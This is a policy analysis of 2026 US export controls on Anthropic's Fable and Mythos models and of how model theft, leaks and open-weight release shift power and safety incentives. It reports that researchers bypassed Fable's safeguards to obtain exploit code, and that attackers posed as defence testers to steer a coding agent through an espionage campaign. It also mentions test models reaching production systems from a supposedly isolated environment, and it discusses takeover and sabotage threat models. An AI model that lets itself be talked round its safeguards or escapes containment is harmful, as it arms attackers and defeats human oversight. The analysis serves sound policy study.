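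Lutnick named the models without distinguishing between their weights and access to them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic took the order to cover all access by foreign nationals, including those it employs. It could not check users' nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Lutnick's next letter supports this broad reading, because it exempted certain organisations "and their foreign national employees", who would normally use the model without receiving its weights. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the exemption and adds that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

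| Date | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence required for every foreign person; Anthropic switches it off for all users | The same |
| 26 June | No licence needed for listed organisations, their foreign staff or Anthropic's foreign staff | No change |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls | Commerce withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Back for a set of American organisations | Back for users worldwide |

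### The disputed reason

Lutnick gave no reason in his letter. According to Anthropic, the government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said this amounted to the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

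Anthropic called the technique narrow and the flaws minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every other model the company tested could write the same exploit code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If so, the order could not have kept that ability from anyone. The government may still have feared that the next technique would give users access to much more, since Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* also mentions a single-source report that officials worried about a China-linked group with access to Mythos.

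Before the models returned, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops harmless programming requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing.

Four House members, two from each party, had asked Lutnick what criteria he used and whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same ability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). S&P Global (2026) reports that in July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

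### Is using a model an export?

Commerce relied partly on a regulation about foreign military intelligence, which applies to specific countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to base a worldwide requirement on those grounds. BIS's own past advice also counted against the requirement, as it did against the later rule on rented chips. Companies had relied on BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 to treat remote use of software as not an export. In January 2026, the House had passed a bill to bring remote access under export law.

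The government could reply that giving users access to a model is equivalent to releasing it, because they can distill it. This is doubtful, according to Harvard Law Review, since the law exempts object code despite the risk of reverse engineering. Distillation also passes on only some of a model's skills.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls a week later, so the courts may never rule on the question in this case.

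### What the order meant for allies

The 2025 rule had given eighteen close allies preferential treatment, but the June letter applied the same restrictions to a British hospital as to a Russian spy agency. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), businesses and governments in allied countries lost access to both models without warning, usually with no remedy under their contracts. The first exemptions did not help most of them, because only American organisations regained access to Mythos. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

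Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or any other ally. That seems right, since Americans lost access too. But an ally planning its cyber defences has to allow for losing access by accident as well as through a hostile act.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia revived GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Few allies could build their own frontier AI in the same way, because the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind it, and the cost of leading models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year.

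Running an open-weight model on domestic chips is cheaper insurance. But many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and Beijing could stop those companies from publishing the next generation.

### The encryption controls of the 1990s

In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export to deny adversaries secure communications. Companies could generally export mass-market software only if it used short keys, typically 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) possible values, so a computer testing a million per second would try them all in under 13 days. At the same rate, trying every value of the 128-bit keys that Americans could use domestically would take about 10²⁵ years.

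People got round the controls quite easily. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released an encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal authorities investigated him for about three years but brought no charges. The controls did not apply to printed books, so PGP's supporters published its source code as a book, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

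American companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign suppliers, and online shops needed strong encryption to protect card numbers. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that encryption source code counted as speech, although it later agreed to rehear the case. By 2000 the government had dropped most of its export restrictions on encryption. Woodward and Rogoyski say the usual lesson is that export controls work poorly on software that people can copy at almost no cost, and they think open-weight models raise the same problem.

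The parallel with encryption is much weaker for closed models. A good programmer could write a strong encryption program from published papers and run it on a home computer. Nobody can work out a frontier model's weights from a paper about it, and producing them takes a costly training run on scarce chips. Controls on weights therefore have a better chance of working than controls on encryption had, provided the developer keeps the weights secret.

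The free-speech argument is probably also weaker for weights than for source code, because programmers can read source code to learn how a program works, but nobody can read a trillion parameters that way.

### Should developers be free to publish weights?

The main argument for restricting open-weight release is that nobody can undo a release. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off within hours and add a filter before switching it on again. If the weights had been released, it could not have done this for copies on thousands of private computers, and the owners of those computers could have removed the safeguards.

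Governments may have very little time to react before a release. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American testing centres, AISI and CAISI, published their assessment on 23 July. In AISI's 32-step simulated attack, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models, and finished the whole attack in one attempt in ten. In a test on 41 flaws in a browser engine, it never ran code of its own choosing, while the best closed models did so on about 20. The testers had disabled the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not see the same results. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Even if Kimi K3 had matched the American models, neither centre could have ordered a Chinese company to keep the weights private.

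Opponents of restrictions make the same point about competition, arguing that American rules would mainly bind American developers while foreign users could download a Chinese model instead. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading and that the United States should regulate AI better at home. CEPA adds that customers value open models because no country can suddenly ban their use. This is a good reason to let American companies publish models roughly as capable as those people can already download, but a much weaker reason to let them publish a frontier model. Publishing one would take away the four to seven months that defenders now have to prepare.

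Published weights also allow outside scrutiny. During the Fable dispute, the public had to rely largely on claims by Anthropic and the government. Researchers with the weights could have repeated some of the tests and studied the network itself. They could not have tested all of Fable's defences, because some were separate filters outside the weights. A developer could instead give the weights only to selected researchers, but LLaMA's weights leaked after being shared that way.

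Another objection is that restrictions concentrate power. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that governments can use safety measures as political leverage over companies. The June order gave some reason for this worry. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking capabilities.

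Open weights would take that leverage away from both the government and the developer. But they spread power less widely than this argument implies, because the number of copies each holder can run still depends on their chips.

A waiting period between a model's launch and the publication of its weights might satisfy some people on both sides. It would give defenders time to fix their systems without banning open models, but it would bind only developers in countries that adopted it.

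## What do thefts and leaks do to the balance of power?

A theft or leak gives more actors a model, but it doesn't make all of them powerful. The effect on polarity (the number of actors able to shape the international order) depends mainly on who gets the weights and how many chips they have.

### Four ways for a model to spread

*Secret theft by a strong rival* gives the same model to two actors that both have many chips. If the owner had been far enough ahead to dominate, the theft moves the world from one dominant power towards two. Countries without the model fall further behind, because two powers now have it. An owner that doesn't notice the theft may keep planning as if it still had its full lead.

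*Theft by a weak state or a criminal group* hardly changes polarity. A thief with one server might run a few hundred copies of a model, while the model's owner can run hundreds of thousands. A few hundred may still be enough to carry out a cyberattack or help develop a weapon.

*A public leak* gives the model to strong rivals, middling countries and criminals at once. Everyone also hears about it, so defenders at least know they have to prepare.

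*Deliberate open release* spreads the weights just as widely, but the developer chooses which model to publish and can test it first. A leak is usually a one-off, whereas a developer that publishes model after model keeps its followers up to date. The philosopher Bostrom explains in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* why this can be good business. A software firm may give away a program to sell more consulting and technical support. By the same logic, a company that rents out chips gains when more people have a good model to run on them.

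### An example with three actors

Suppose an actor's usable power is its compute multiplied by the quality of its best model. All the numbers here are invented. The leader has 10 units of compute and a model of quality 4, a rival has 3 units and a model of quality 2, and a small state has 0.1 units and a model of quality 1.

| Event | Leader | Rival | Small state | Leader's advantage over the rival | Leader's advantage over the small state |
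|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 6 | 0.1 | 6.7 times | 400 times |
| The rival steals the leader's model | 40 | 12 | 0.1 | 3.3 times | 400 times |
| The small state steals it | 40 | 6 | 0.4 | 6.7 times | 100 times |
| The leader's model leaks, or the leader publishes it | 40 | 12 | 0.4 | 3.3 times | 100 times |
| The rival publishes its own model | 40 | 6 | 0.2 | 6.7 times | 200 times |

The leader's original advantage over the rival is a ratio of 10/3 in compute and 4/2 in model quality. Theft reduces the quality ratio to 1 but doesn't change the compute ratio. After a public leak, all three actors have the same model and differ only in compute.

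The last row resembles the situation in 2026, when most of the best open-weight models came from Chinese developers who were behind the frontier. Publishing a weaker model helps anyone who had a worse one, but it doesn't narrow the gap at the top.

With only three actors, a leak looks much like a theft by the rival. The two differ more clearly if we add three middling countries, each with compute of 3 and a model of quality 1. Suppose, as another invented rule, that any actor with at least a fifth of the leader's power counts as a pole. The world starts with one pole. If the rival steals the model, there are two poles. If the model leaks, each middling country's power rises from 3 to 12, and there are five poles. The real distribution of chips is much more lopsided, with the United States and China holding about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI, so a leak would probably create few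 new great powers.

Bostrom similarly argues that if openness gives everyone the same algorithms, the main remaining differences will be in compute and data, and influence over AI will roughly follow existing wealth and power. He makes an exception for a world where chips are plentiful and only one idea is missing. Sharing everything else would then help small groups, since any of them might find the missing idea.

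Multiplying compute by quality also treats the two as interchangeable. If only the better model can do some important task, no number of weaker copies can replace it, and the theft is worth more than the table shows. But the thief's gain shrinks within months unless the thief steals again or learns to improve the model.

### Harms that need only one copy

For some harms, the number of actors with a capable model matters more than the power of each. Suppose that each holder has a chance *h* of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of the others. With *n* holders, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

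1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ

If *h* is 0.1%, the yearly risk is 0.2% with two holders and 63% with a thousand. These numbers are also invented, and most people who download a model don't want to harm anyone. But the formula shows why a leak can be far more dangerous than a theft by one strong state, even though both affect the leader's advantage over its rival equally. Bostrom applies this reasoning to an engineered microbe that is cheap to make and very costly to defend against. Its release becomes harder to avoid as more independent actors become able to make it.

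Cyberattacks already show how much one user of a model can do. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the attackers told Anthropic's coding agent that it was testing defences, and the agent then did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Only a few intrusions succeeded. Anthropic could see what the group was doing because the group used its service, but with stolen weights the group could have worked unobserved. Compute was not a major obstacle either. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that a full attempt at a simulated company intrusion cost about £65, although no public model had yet completed it.

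In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner says she thinks that trying to keep dangerous AI abilities from spreading is the wrong main response. She writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. She calls the time between the two an *adaptation buffer*, during which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) also treats adaptation as a necessary complement to controls on AI's abilities.

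A secret theft removes the buffer for the thief without warning the defenders, and a leak removes it for everyone. But defenders can start some adaptation without a warning. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the AI-assisted campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as default passwords and systems without the latest updates.

### When does a lead become permanent?

The three-actor example also leaves out the possibility that a lead becomes too large for a rival to close. RAND calls such a lead a *decisive economic advantage*. The leader uses AI to make its economy more productive and reinvests the gains in more AI, so the gap keeps growing. RAND's model compares blocs by how advanced their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware and capital they have. Stolen weights give a thief more advanced AI, but not wider use of it or more hardware and capital.

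Suppose a lead grows by itself when it is above a threshold of five times and shrinks when it is below. In the example, the leader starts 6.7 times ahead and would eventually dominate. A theft by the rival cuts the lead to 3.3 times, so the rival can catch up. If the threshold were three, the leader would still dominate after the theft, though probably later. The rival could have caught up without the theft if the threshold were ten. A theft has its largest effect when the leader is a little past the threshold. Nobody knows where the threshold is or whether there is one.

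Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* uses a stronger idea, a *decisive strategic advantage*. He defines it as an advantage "sufficient for complete world domination", as quoted by a reader in *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), part of an online reading group. According to *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, his main argument is that an AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or less, so whoever started first could finish before anyone else began. *The polarity problem draft* begins with a similar thought about AI systems that seek power for themselves. If the first gains power quickly compared with the lag before the second, it can stop the second from gaining as much.

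A theft shortens the lag, but whether that changes the outcome depends on the speed of this *takeoff*. Take a rival seven months behind, with enough chips to use whatever it steals:

- If the takeoff lasts two days, the leader finishes long before the rival starts. A thief would need to have the weights already, and a limit on outgoing data could easily delay the copying until it was too late.
- If it lasts three months, the leader still wins without a theft, but a theft in the first few weeks gives the rival a real chance.
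- If it lasts two years, the rival is well into its own takeoff before the leader finishes. A theft helps it but probably doesn't decide the matter.

Many people expect something like the slow case. As Daniel Kokotajlo describes their view in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, AI progress would resemble the Industrial Revolution, with many projects sharing advances through trade and "technology stealing", so no project would get far ahead. Kokotajlo disputes this conclusion. Theft can also help the leader, which can collect its followers' ideas while guarding its own better than they do. Theft evens out power only if the followers gain more from it than the leader does.

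Even a very large technical lead might not be decisive. In Grace's reading group, one reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities soon after 1945. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its army and most of its industry in 1941 and 1942, so the loss of a few cities would not have crippled it. Grace added that even if the country could have done this, a small group within it would have struggled to. An AI company would face much the same difficulty, because it operates under a government with an army and police.

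Nuclear weapons also limit what an AI lead can achieve today. One example, from a podcast discussion hosted by Luisa Rodriguez, is a country whose AI lets it destroy 95% of an enemy's nuclear forces in a first strike. If the enemy has 300 warheads, 15 survive, which is enough to destroy several large cities. According to the discussion, cyberattacks on the networks that connect leaders to their weapons are perhaps the most plausible way to overcome this deterrent. So a nuclear-armed rival that fails to steal the best model is not defenceless, though it could become more vulnerable if AI progressed very fast.

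### What a narrower lead does to safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

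A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e*, the "enmity" between teams, runs from 0 (it doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (losing is as bad as a disaster).

Suppose that everyone knows the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team has to reduce its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

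*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity (Δ/*e*), up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.4, it chooses 0.8, which leaves a 20% chance of disaster. If a theft cuts the lead to 0.1 and everyone knows it, the leader chooses 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss theft, but their model can be applied to a theft that stays secret. The leader still thinks it is 0.4 ahead and keeps its safety level at 0.8. The thief knows the real gap is 0.1, so it can win with a safety level just under 0.7. That is worth about 0.7 to the thief, against 0.4 for staying behind. The chance of disaster is then a little over 30%, higher than before the theft but far below the 80% that follows once the leader finds out. In reality, a leader that discovers a theft can also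 shut the thief out or improve its security, but in the model it can only lower its safety level.

More competitors usually raise the chance of disaster. With an enmity of 1, capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and everyone's capability public, the chance is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. It is only 50% for two teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. A public leak could therefore increase the danger both by adding teams and by showing them how good the leader's model is. But extra teams reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking.

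The percentages depend entirely on the model's assumptions, which include a single race, no limit on chips and no chance to negotiate. The model is more useful for showing that enmity matters as much as the size of the lead. With a lead of 0.1, halving enmity from 0.5 to 0.25 doubles the leader's safety level to 0.4.

Bostrom describes two problems with a narrow lead. First, some safety work may be possible only when the AI is nearly finished. If that work takes six months, a leader with a shorter lead must skip it or let someone else go first. The four to seven months by which open-weight models usually trail the frontier would barely be enough, and a late theft by a capable rival could remove most of the lead. Second, safety measures might make the AI less effective. In the three-actor example, the leader could accept a safeguard that cut its output to a fifth and still have 8 to the rival's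 6. After the theft the rival has 12, so the same safeguard would put the leader behind.

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes in detail how a theft could make a pause harder. Early in 2027, China steals the weights of the leading American company's model, and the United States responds with cyberattacks on the Chinese project. Later the Americans find signs that a newer model is deceiving them, and they have to decide whether to slow down with China only about two months behind. The story has a different ending for each choice. It gives no evidence of how likely a theft is to make a pause harder.

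### Sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* relies on sabotage to restrain the superpowers. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

Theft could make sabotage less likely, because a rival that has the leader's model has less reason to fear being left behind. But the access a spy needs to copy the weights may also be enough to corrupt a training run. A company that finds an intruder can't be sure whether the intruder came to steal or to sabotage, so it could mistake a theft for the start of an attack.

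Better security can also increase the risk of an early attack, because a rival that can't see how far a project has got may assume the worst. Governments could reduce this risk by letting each other verify some facts about their largest projects without revealing the weights, though no such arrangement exists.

Sabotage also works much better before a model spreads than afterwards. Destroying data centres limits what a holder can do with the weights, but it doesn't remove copies elsewhere. It is almost useless against a criminal group that has a few servers in an unknown place and no large data centre to lose. This helps explain why *Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes keeping weights from rogue actors. A leak would defeat that policy even if deterrence between the superpowers worked perfectly.

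The nuclear record suggests that governments strike first only in some circumstances. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, but the United States did not attack the Soviet bomb programme while it had a nuclear monopoly. Attacking data centres in a nuclear-armed country would be much more dangerous for the attacker than attacking those of a weaker state. Covert sabotage seems more likely than an open attack, partly because the attacker can deny it.

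### How leaders and rivals might react

A developer that fears imitation may *keep its best models internal*. Competitors then can't distill them, but spies can still steal the weights, and the developer gives up revenue. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, though mainly because of its hacking ability. Graylin and Rosenwasser warn that some of the most serious future risks may come from models that companies use internally, which rules about public release don't cover. An incident in July 2026 supports their warning. OpenAI was testing models with reduced safeguards in what it believed was an isolated environment when, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, the models reached Hugging Face's production systems.

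There is better evidence that developers *tighten secrecy*. Many hide their models' reasoning, and Anthropic has given up revenue to make distillation harder. Secrecy has other drawbacks. Bostrom points out that talented researchers often prefer employers who let them publish, because it builds their reputation, and that closed laboratories waste effort by repeating each other's work. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other enough to reach an agreement. If governments take over security, Graylin and Rosenwasser expect national security agencies to be biased towards secrecy and central control.

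A leader might also *invest less* if it expected others to take the results. If a company thinks there is a 20% chance of a theft that would halve its revenue from a model, its expected revenue falls by 10%, so it would cancel only projects that were barely worth doing. Bostrom gives several reasons why companies invest even when others can freely use their ideas. Copying takes time, so the inventor has the market to itself for a while, and a company that does original research is better able to use what others discover.

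So far, fear of imitation has not stopped investment. An internal Google memo leaked in 2023 said the leading laboratories had "no moat", meaning no lasting protection against competitors. Since then, Woodward and Rogoyski write, frontier AI has attracted extraordinary amounts of capital, and most of the leading laboratories carry more debt relative to income than companies in almost any other industry would accept. Investors might have put in even more without the competition, but nobody can observe that. Short leads may also push developers to spend more, since a company that stops improving its models soon loses its customers.

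The evidence suggests that a serious power won't slow down and wait because it is confident of stealing the next model. Theft is more likely to change what it works on. The Soviet Union first copied the stolen American bomb design, but it still built an enormous programme. Chinese companies accused of distilling American models have kept publishing their own training methods, and China keeps spending on chip factories. A state that relied entirely on theft would be helpless if its access ended, and it would have few people able to improve what it stole.

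### Does theft make the world more stable?

The argument that theft can stabilise the balance of power starts from the danger of monopoly. A government or company with a decisive AI lead could impose its will on other countries and its own citizens. A rival that saw this coming might attack while it still could. If the rival can steal the model instead, neither side can dominate, and neither has to attack. The Soviet bomb ended the American monopoly in 1949, and the two superpowers then avoided direct war for four decades, though with several close calls. Bostrom quotes Elon Musk making a related argument for openness in 2015, that the best defence against misuse of AI is "to empower as many people as possible to have AI".

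Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, takes the opposite view in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He thinks China has a clear path to competing with the United States unless American laboratories become much more secure, and that the greatest danger is a tight race in which both sides abandon caution. He argues that each month of lead gives the leader more time to work on safety. This assumes the leader would use the time that way, which a company under pressure from investors or a government that wants to turn its lead into dominance might not do.

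A balance between two countries with the same model could also be less stable than Cold War nuclear deterrence. That deterrence became fairly stable because each side could hide enough weapons to strike back after an attack. Copies of model weights are even easier to hide, but they can do little without large data centres, which are hard to hide. Each country could therefore still fear a first strike on its chips. Any parity gained by theft also lasts only until the leader trains a clearly better model.

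A country that obtains the leader's model through a theft or leak gets its faults as well as its abilities. Bostrom notes that AI systems built from one template may share a flaw in how people control them. If the leader's model would eventually escape control, a second country running it adds another place where that can happen, and neither copy can be relied on to restrain the other.

The argument that theft can stabilise the balance of power is strongest when the thief is a single strong rival that would otherwise face permanent domination, and only if the model is controllable and both sides have time to adjust. It barely applies to theft by a criminal group, which adds danger without checking anyone's power. A public leak could check a monopoly just as effectively as theft by the rival, but it would also arm everyone else who has a few chips.
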